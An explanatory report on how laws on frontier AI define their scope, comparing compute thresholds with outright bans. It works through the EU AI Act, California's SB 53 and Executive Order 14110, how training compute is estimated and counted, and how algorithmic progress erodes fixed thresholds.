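# Regulating AI by compute thresholds or by simpler bans: how each is defined, and which can pass into law

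## What a law on advanced AI has to define

Frontier AI regulation is existing and proposed law on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These are currently the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which a few companies build at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Legislators worry that such systems could help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and that later ones could escape their developers' control. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California followed in 2025 with a narrower law, SB 53. Both allow companies to keep building powerful models but impose duties on those that do. Blunter proposals would ban building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields, or ban any training run above a fixed size.

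Whether it chooses a compute threshold or a simpler ban, a legislature has to define which systems or companies the law covers. "Frontier model" has no self-evident meaning. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, when drafters leave such a term vague, companies that cannot tell whether the law applies to them either spend money complying when they need not or break the law without knowing. Vague terms also reduce the public's protection and lead to more litigation.

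### The trigger and the obligation

A law's trigger is the test that decides whether it applies, and its obligations are what a covered company must then do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) treat the two separately. They want a trigger based on facts about companies, such as annual spending on AI research, rather than facts about individual models. They take no position on what those companies should have to do, and note that light or strict requirements would fit their scheme equally well.

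Laws and proposals can attach very different obligations to the same trigger. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations of compute (the arithmetic used in training) must by default test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which use the same threshold. Two of them, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre, would require a licence above it. The third, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would prohibit training above it.

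A legislature could also attach a stricter obligation to 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, where the obligation is so far mild. The law firm summary *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that a developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model and has annual revenue over $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website, describing how it governs, tests and secures its models. Requiring approval of the framework would turn the law into a licensing regime, and prohibiting training above the threshold would turn it into a ban.

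Proposals can also impose the same obligation but set different triggers. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the compute threshold above which proposals forbid training varies a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank review of state and international rules, found a similar pattern among less restrictive laws, which largely agree on duties such as disclosing a safety plan and assessing dangerous capabilities but differ on what they govern.

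A ban also needs a defined trigger. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, prohibits training runs above a specified amount of compute, so it is a compute threshold with a harsh obligation. A ban on superintelligence contains no number, so it depends on how the law defines "superintelligence". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces a draft treaty under which states may not develop superintelligence "by any means". Because nobody knows when further progress would produce it, the draft also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it, and somebody will have to decide which activities those are.

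### What the compute number counts

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car travels. In that comparison, a chip's performance, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), is like the car's speed.

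The figures are powers of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about 116 days. A threshold in FLOP treats both cases the same because the total number of operations is the same.

People often confuse total operations with operations per second. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as covering models that take more than 10^26 operations "per second" to train. The bill counted total operations. A machine that fast would need a hundred billion of the chips in the example, so the law would cover nobody. Some proposals do set limits in FLOP/s. Miotti and colleagues, for example, would require a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s and impose a prohibition from 10^19 FLOP/s. Those limits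 apply to the power of the hardware, not to the amount of arithmetic used to train a given model.

### Rules and standards

A compute threshold is what lawyers call a rule, because the legislature fixes its content in advance, as it does with a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. A requirement to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. A court decides after the event what speed was reasonable given the road and the weather.

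*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual economic account of whether a rule or a standard is cheaper. A rule typically costs more to create, because someone has to work out the right speed limit in advance. A standard costs more to use, because each driver has to work out what it requires and a court then has to do the same work again. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often people use the law. Suppose a rule costs an extra F to write and saves s each time someone applies it. The rule is cheaper once the number of applications exceeds F/s. If the extra drafting costs $10 million and each application saves $100, the break-even point is 100,000 applications, which a speed limit passes quickly. If a situation comes up rarely, and differently each time, the savings may never cover the extra cost of drafting.

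On that count, frontier AI looks like a case for standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and the technology changes so quickly that a careful rule written this year may be wrong next year. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view about obligations in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend that regulators start mostly with high-level principles (e.g. that frontier systems should be safe and secure), watch closely how developers comply, and move toward specific rules as understanding improves.

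The trigger, however, is better set by a rule in advance. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas courts decide what a standard requires only after people have acted. A court's later judgment is little use when the harm is a catastrophe. Schuett and colleagues point out that a developer must be able to tell whether a law applies before the duty falls due. If the duty comes before training, nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, since capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. The developer can, however, estimate how much compute it will use.

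Schuett and colleagues are right to treat rules and standards as the ends of a spectrum, because drafters often mix the two. SB 1047 used a rule as its trigger, 10^26 operations of training compute, but its obligation was close to a standard, since developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on taking office, had two triggers. One was a broad description of models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security". The other was a 10^26 test for reporting, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions.

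### Proxies, and two ways of missing

A road authority wants to prevent crashes, but it limits speed, which a radar gun can measure. Speed is a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for what matters. Every proxy is over-inclusive, covering some harmless cases, and under-inclusive, missing some harmful ones. A sober driver doing 110 on an empty, dry motorway breaks the limit but endangers almost nobody, while a driver doing 90 in thick fog obeys it and may well kill someone. A law that said "drive at a reasonable speed" could get both cases right, but people would have to argue about each one.

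Schuett and colleagues note that training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an example of under-inclusion, a tool that a threshold for giant general-purpose models would miss. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known biochemical agents. Thresholds tend to become over-inclusive later, as computing gets cheaper and more ordinary models cross a line that once covered only frontier models. This was perhaps the most common complaint about SB 1047's threshold.

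These problems do not rule out compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who dislike them, accept that the law uses proxies constantly and object only to compute as the proxy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to decide what outcome they want before they choose one. The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge a gap, since models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and the state may then need another law.

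Drafters can reduce under-inclusion at the risk of over-inclusion, or the reverse, and changing a single conjunction may be enough to do it. SB 1047 as the state senate passed it in May 2024 covered a model that exceeded 10^26 operations in training *or* could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test was meant to prevent under-inclusion, because better algorithms would let small models match large ones. The final version covered a model that exceeded 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Requiring both limited over-inclusion as prices fell, but it left out efficient small models.

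How much an error matters depends on the obligation, so the two parts are not fully independent. A harmless developer caught by SB 53 publishes an unnecessary document, while one caught by a training cap has to stop work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute as an initial filter, followed by closer scrutiny that can release harmless models. A ban with no route to approval lacks that second stage, so its supporters have to get the trigger right the first time or accept over-inclusion for the sake of safety. Someone who thinks a single miss could be catastrophic may consider that a small sacrifice.

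### Three meanings of "simple"

Bans have a reputation for being simpler than thresholds. A law can be simple in three ways. It is simple to state if one sentence can explain it to a non-specialist, simple to apply if a company or an inspector can easily tell whether a case falls under it, and simple to defend if a politician can explain in public why the law draws the line where it does.

A law's length is often a poor guide to how easy it is to apply. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how much detail a law contains from when that detail is decided, and a short law may have left its detail to be decided later. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is shorter than any schedule of speed limits but much harder to apply. A schedule that varies by road, vehicle and season could fill pages, yet the driver only has to read the sign.

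A compute threshold is fairly easy to apply, at least compared with the alternatives, but hard to defend to the public. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no finding in the machine-learning literature marks out 10^26 operations as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. Most of SB 1047's supporters answered that the figure was a rough proxy, meant to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. That answer is reasonable, but it takes some explaining. A speed limit is arbitrary too, but drivers accept it because they know from experience what 100 kilometres an hour feels like, while hardly anyone has a feel for 10^26 operations.

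A ban on superintelligence has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a compute threshold. One sentence can state the ban and more or less explain the reason for it, but the ban is hard to apply. An inspector examining a half-trained model has to decide whether it is superintelligence or a step toward it.

The table sorts five kinds of rule by what triggers them and what they require. The EU AI Act is the example of a capability test because the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on what it can do, even if its training used fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations.

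| Kind of rule | Trigger | Obligation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Training compute above 10^26, plus revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework | California's SB 53 |
| Licence | Training compute above 10^25 | Obtain approval | Proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre |
| Capability test | Evidence of what the model can do | Test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents | EU AI Act, designation by the Commission |
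| Training cap | Training compute above a set amount | Do not train | Regime in *The Closing Window* |
| Superintelligence ban | Work that would produce superintelligence or materially advance toward it | Do not develop or deploy | Draft treaty in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* |

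## Training compute as a legal trigger

To find out whether a compute threshold applies, a developer has to estimate the total number of operations in a training run, starting from either the model or the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, covers both methods and suggests that regulators compare the two results to check what a developer declares.

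### Estimating the number

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, so four more operations. The usual estimate is therefore:

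training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, attributes the same figure to RTR, an Austrian regulator. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under California's threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have crossed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens and California's after about 41 trillion.

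The formula assumes a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token would need about 3.7 × 10^24 operations to train on the same text as Llama. That is below the EU line, even though the model has more than twice as many parameters as Llama. The formula also leaves out some smaller amounts of arithmetic, but an error of 10 or 20 per cent would not move Llama across either line.

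The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the time they run and the share of that speed they reach. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, about 53,000 A100s would reach the EU threshold in a week. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data from each other. Ten thousand chips rated at 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed would need about 110 days to do as much arithmetic as the Llama run.

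Many companies do not publish the inputs to either method, so most figures for leading models are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose database Heim and Koessler use, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26. By these estimates, GPT-4 exceeds only the EU threshold, while Grok 4 used fifty times the EU threshold and five times California's. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that was officially reported to have used more than 10^25 operations, and of no model anywhere officially reported to have used more than 10^26.

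### The legal definitions

The table compares the EU AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53.

| Law | Line | Key wording | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations" | The law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" | In force |
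| Executive Order 14110, general models | More than 10^26 | A "quantity of computing power" used in training, counted in "integer or floating-point operations" | The company reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, biological models | More than 10^23 | "using primarily biological sequence data" | The same | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The same two phrases as the order's general line | The model is a "frontier model" | In force |

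The two American texts count "integer or floating-point" operations, while the EU text counts only floating-point ones. This makes little practical difference today because nearly all AI training uses floating-point arithmetic. But if developers moved to integer arithmetic, the EU threshold, read literally, would not cover their models, and Heim and Koessler advise the EU to say "operations" instead.

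**The EU AI Act.** The Act's underlying test is capability, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets it. Under *Article 51*, which the European Commission publishes online, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have them until somebody shows otherwise.

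The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out how a provider can do so. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. Erben and colleagues propose that the duty should start before training, when a developer commits the resources for its main training run. Along with the notice, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. A company might plausibly qualify for the exception if it used 2 × 10^25 operations on a run that went badly and produced a model far behind the leaders. It would be much harder for a company to qualify if its model performed about as well as its rivals'.

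The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to Heim and Koessler, the criteria in an annex to the Act include the model's size, its training data, what it can do and how many people use it, and the law presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider must wait six months after a designation before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk.

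The EU rules also contain a second, lower number that is easy to confuse with this one. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission uses 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text, and can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of those models have lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The Llama model exceeds both numbers, but a weather-forecasting model could exceed 10^23 and still fall outside the definition because it does only one thing.

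In Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, legislators described the higher figure as an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can change it without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure made under powers the Act gives it.

The Commission had not used that power by the summer of 2026. Its online text, which includes the amendments of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 as the threshold. Those amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

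France and Germany nevertheless wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The following February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note that MLex had seen. By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Erben and colleagues had by then recommended 10^26, which would match California's threshold.

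Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones. They also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and the results of their tests for dangerous behaviour. The government could not use the order's compute threshold to refuse permission for a run.

The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, was a thousand times lower. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this made sense. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many laboratories. There is also much less evidence that more compute reliably makes such tools more capable, and data quality matters more. A biological threshold may therefore be more burdensome and less informative than a general one, although the danger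 it addresses is more specific.

California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, applies its threshold of 10^26 operations only to "foundation models". These are models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A chess program trained with 10^27 operations would not qualify. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by stopping the original run just below 10^26 and doing the rest as fine-tuning.

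A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training such a model, if it has used or intends to use that much compute. A developer that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is covered from the first day of training, before the model can do anything. Unlike the EU rule, the definition doesn't allow for rebuttal, so a model above the threshold remains a frontier model even if its performance is disappointing. It also gives no official the power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold. SB 53 is therefore easier to apply than the EU rule but leaves less room to correct misclassified models.

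By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These considerations are also among the main reasons for using compute as a trigger.

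### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best metric for picking out general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Their most important premise, which they say is perhaps also the most controversial, is that compute correlates with risk. The evidence begins with scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (the size of its prediction errors) falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute rises. Models with a lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend. People also rely on them more heavily, which makes their failures more harmful.

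Each of these steps has exceptions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from marking each answer simply right or wrong, but that is how a user who needs the right answer would judge it. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

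Each imperfect link between compute and risk also weakens the correlation between them. Suppose the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk were each 0.8. If nothing else connected compute with risk, their correlation would be only about 0.5. These figures are invented, but they show why Heim and Koessler can believe in scaling laws and still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, add that the link between the main training run and capability has weakened as developers find other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer.

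The premise about timing is stronger. A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of data before training starts, so it can use the formula to calculate compute in advance. Since a large run costs millions of dollars, it will have done this calculation anyway to set a budget. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft. The alternative is to forecast the model's capabilities, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable.

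Compute is also easy to measure, since a developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. There is no standard method, but Heim and Koessler think the details matter little when the largest runs grow about fourfold each year. They would count only the main training run, unlike the EU and California, and disagreements over what to include cause more trouble than their view suggests. Even so, calculating a total is far easier than proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's answer, so a tester may miss an ability because of how they worded the question.

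Training compute is also hard to game. A company could design a dangerous model to do badly on a particular test, but if it cuts training compute while using the same methods, it gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. Heim and Koessler treat this as ordinary technical progress, not evasion, but a regulator has to worry about the resulting model either way.

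They also claim that outsiders can verify compute. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and can report this without seeing the customer's code or data. But Ansari finds that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them. Billing records could help immediately, but they do not cover companies that train in their own data centres, as some of the largest developers do. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of experiments, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide their training. Chips that securely count their own operations still need years of development.

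How serious this gap is depends on who might lie. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that a company spending hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to risk deceiving the government about it. That seems reasonable for a large American company facing a reporting duty, but it is less reassuring when a developer that reports honestly would have to stop, or when the developer is a foreign state.

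Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, based on optimistic 2024 rental prices and excluding staff and all computing except the main run. Few start-ups or university groups can pay that, although compute keeps getting cheaper. Transformer's article adds that a law without any such filter would have to require dangerous-capability tests on every new model, including thousands that clearly pose no such risk. Large companies could afford those tests much more easily than smaller competitors.

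### A filter, and what it can justify

The case for training compute rests on comparison with other metrics. In Heim and Koessler's first-pass ranking of eleven metrics, compute gets only a medium score for its correlation with risk. Capability tests score higher, and direct estimates of risk higher still. Compute comes out ahead because it scores well on measurement, verification and resistance to gaming, and because a developer knows it before training. The scores are Heim and Koessler's judgements, and another expert could reasonably change several of them. But they already accept that compute measures risk badly, so that objection alone does not refute their argument. A critic has to name a better metric that a regulator can use equally early.

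They therefore want compute to serve only as an "initial filter", with tests and risk assessments determining which safeguards a developer above the compute threshold must adopt. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological assessment, and the EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Problems that do not depend on a model's size, such as copyright infringement or a biased hiring tool, need separate rules.

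Heim and Koessler argue that a crude proxy such as training compute should trigger light, easily reversed duties, while burdensome duties that are hard to reverse need better evidence. The executive order fits this principle because it mainly required information. The EU Act mostly fits because providers can contest the presumption, although it also requires them to reduce risks and secure their models before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. SB 53 doesn't let developers contest the trigger, but it fits because its duties are light.

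A prohibition on training above 10^25 or 10^26 operations is hard to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's view of compute thresholds. They accept precautionary measures based on compute if developers can drop them once tests show that a model is safe, but a model that nobody may train can never be tested. They also hold that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, other things being equal, whereas some proposed training caps are as low as 10^24 operations. Supporters of a cap have a serious reply. Using compute to select models for testing still requires training them first, which offers little protection if the danger arises during training or if a thief copies the model before the tests are finished. A regulator can apply a compute cap before training starts.

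## Why a compute number is hard to specify and keep current

The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token estimates the compute for a single uninterrupted training run on existing text. Frontier training is rarely that simple, because developers abandon and restart runs, train on text generated by other models, and use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Someone has to decide how much of this computation counts toward a legal threshold.

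The most detailed official answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers.

### What goes into the total

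The Commission defines training compute in two ways, so one model can have two correct totals. To check whether a model passes 10^23 operations, which indicates that it is general-purpose, a provider counts only the operations that directly change the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, the provider counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The Commission does not mention failed training runs, and California's definition also leaves open whether they count. Suppose a developer trains a model for 6 × 10^24 operations, sees its errors rising, and returns to a copy saved at 4 × 10^24. It trains that copy for another 5 × 10^24 operations and releases the result. The developer has performed 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but discarded the results of 2 × 10^24 of them. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by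 humans", such as exploratory research. On the most natural reading, that exemption covers the discarded operations, so the total is 9 × 10^24 and the model stays below the EU threshold.

**Generated training data.** If a developer generates 100 samples of text and trains on the best 10, the European Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token. If a 200-billion-parameter model generates 20 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 2 trillion, generating the full 20 trillion uses 8 × 10^24 operations, which is four-fifths of the EU threshold before training on the text begins.

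However, the Commission exempts failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. A developer that generates three batches and discards two entirely could plausibly call this either selection, which counts toward the compute total, or two failed experiments, which don't. The Commission also exempts generated text that is already public, because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text.

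**Reinforcement learning.** The Commission does not name this technique either, but its other rules more or less settle how to count it. The rule on generated data includes discarded samples, which points to counting every attempt the model generates, as well as the parameter updates. Suppose a developer keeps one attempt in eight. For every token the model learns from, it generates eight, at two operations per parameter each. Those 16 operations, plus six for learning from the kept token, make 22 per parameter, against six if only parameter updates count. A training stage with 4 × 10^24 operations of parameter updates would come to about 1.5 × 10^25 on the full count.

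Many developers also use a separate "reward model" to score the attempts. The Commission exempts the compute used to train this model but has no specific rule on the compute used to run it. California's statute counts reinforcement learning but has no rule for discarded attempts.

**Teacher models.** In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute the teacher used to generate any non-public text for the student. Suppose the teacher was trained with 10^26 operations, the student's own training takes 3 × 10^24, and generating the teacher's text takes 2 × 10^24. The student's total is 5 × 10^24, although it may be considerably more capable than that figure suggests. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26, but it would also put a tiny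 phone model that learned from the same teacher above 10^26. The exclusion keeps such tiny models from being counted as large ones, but it also lets some capable models fall below a threshold. A developer that merges existing models by combining their parameters, however, must add up the compute used to train all of them.

Some smaller rules affect how closely the two methods of estimating compute agree. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations per parameter to the usual six. A count based on hardware use may include this extra work, but the Commission says providers can leave it out. They can also leave out compute spent on testing a model, which is sensible because a safety law should not count testing against a developer. All operations count equally whatever their numerical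 precision, although chips perform low-precision operations much faster.

Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent, so a provider that reports between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could actually be on either side of the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler would probably consider this error minor. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year, a 30 per cent error equals about ten weeks of growth. The choice of what to count matters more. In the reinforcement-learning example, it changes the total by a factor of 3.7, which equals about eleven months of growth.

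### When a modified model becomes a new one

The European Commission treats every update a developer makes to its own model as part of the same model, whose "lifecycle" begins with the large pre-training run. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations and a year later adds 4 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, which crosses the EU threshold even if the developer sells the new version under a different name. Developers below the threshold therefore have to keep a running total of operations for as long as they work on a model.

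Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is a modification that used more than a third of the original's training compute.

The test is relative because the same modification costs more on a larger model. If the original has P parameters and its developer trained it on D tokens, its training took about 6 × P × D operations. Training it further on d tokens takes about 6 × P × d. The modification exceeds a third of the original when:

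6 × P × d > ⅓ × 6 × P × D, which simplifies to d > D/3

For ordinary further training of the whole model, the model's size cancels out, so the test is whether the second company used more than a third as much data as the first. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, a company would have to train on more than 5.2 trillion additional tokens, which would take about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 would not meet the indicator, even though its modification alone exceeded the EU compute threshold.

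If a company does not know how much compute trained the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. A modification that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations would exceed both figures. The same modification can therefore make a company a provider or not, depending on what the company knows about the original model.

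The indicator also measures the size of a modification, which may have little to do with its effects. Imagine that a translation company adds 40 per cent to a model's training compute to cover more languages, while a drug company adds 1 per cent to train it on specialised biological data. Only the translation company meets the indicator, although the drug company may have changed the model's risks more. The Commission could still find that the drug company had made a significant change, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But the company could hardly have predicted that finding, and predictability is the main attraction of a numerical test.

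The one-third test has little effect for now. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may reach it and describes it as mainly forward-looking. In late August 2026, the Commission's website still had the July 2025 guidelines and no newer version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from the same summer, also still gives 10^23 as the threshold for general-purpose models.

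A company that meets the test needs documentation and a copyright policy only for its modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

### When several firms contribute

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If a bank pays a laboratory to build a model and then sells it as the bank's own, the bank is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a public website, the developer, not the website, remains the provider.

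A compute threshold is harder to apply when a consortium trains the model. Suppose five universities each contribute 3 × 10^24 operations to a shared model. Each contribution is well below the 10^25 threshold, but the threshold applies to the model, which has used 1.5 × 10^25. The European Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and that each case needs its own assessment. Somebody also has to add up the contributions. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from an AI company's research arm, warns that this is difficult when several parties develop a model in turn, and especially when they train it together on their own hardware and keep their data private.

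Cohere identifies a similar problem with products that chain models, feeding one model's output into the next. Adding up the compute of every model in the chain may exaggerate the risk, while counting each model separately may not reflect what the whole system can do.

Training compute can also be harder to estimate when a model crosses borders. Suppose an American developer supplies a model outside the EU to a French company, which builds it into a product it sells in Europe. The American developer is normally the provider. But if it has clearly excluded the EU market, the French company becomes the provider and has to estimate the training compute of a model it did not train, possibly without the records it needs.

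When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the customer chooses the data but the developer's computers change the parameters, so it is also unclear who has modified the model. The Commission suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding this. That would usually point to the developer, even though the customer knows more about what the new data is for.

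### What better algorithms do to a fixed line

Even a perfectly defined total would soon correspond to a different level of capability, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 / r^t after t years. The table shows the result for three values of r.

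| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, then after about 25 months a developer could match a model that only just reached California's threshold while staying below the EU's, which is ten times lower. If it falls by a factor of six each year, this would take about 15 months.

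Published estimates cover most of this range. OpenAI researchers calculated in 2020 that training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. For language models, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8x to 5.3x). In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about 4x a year.

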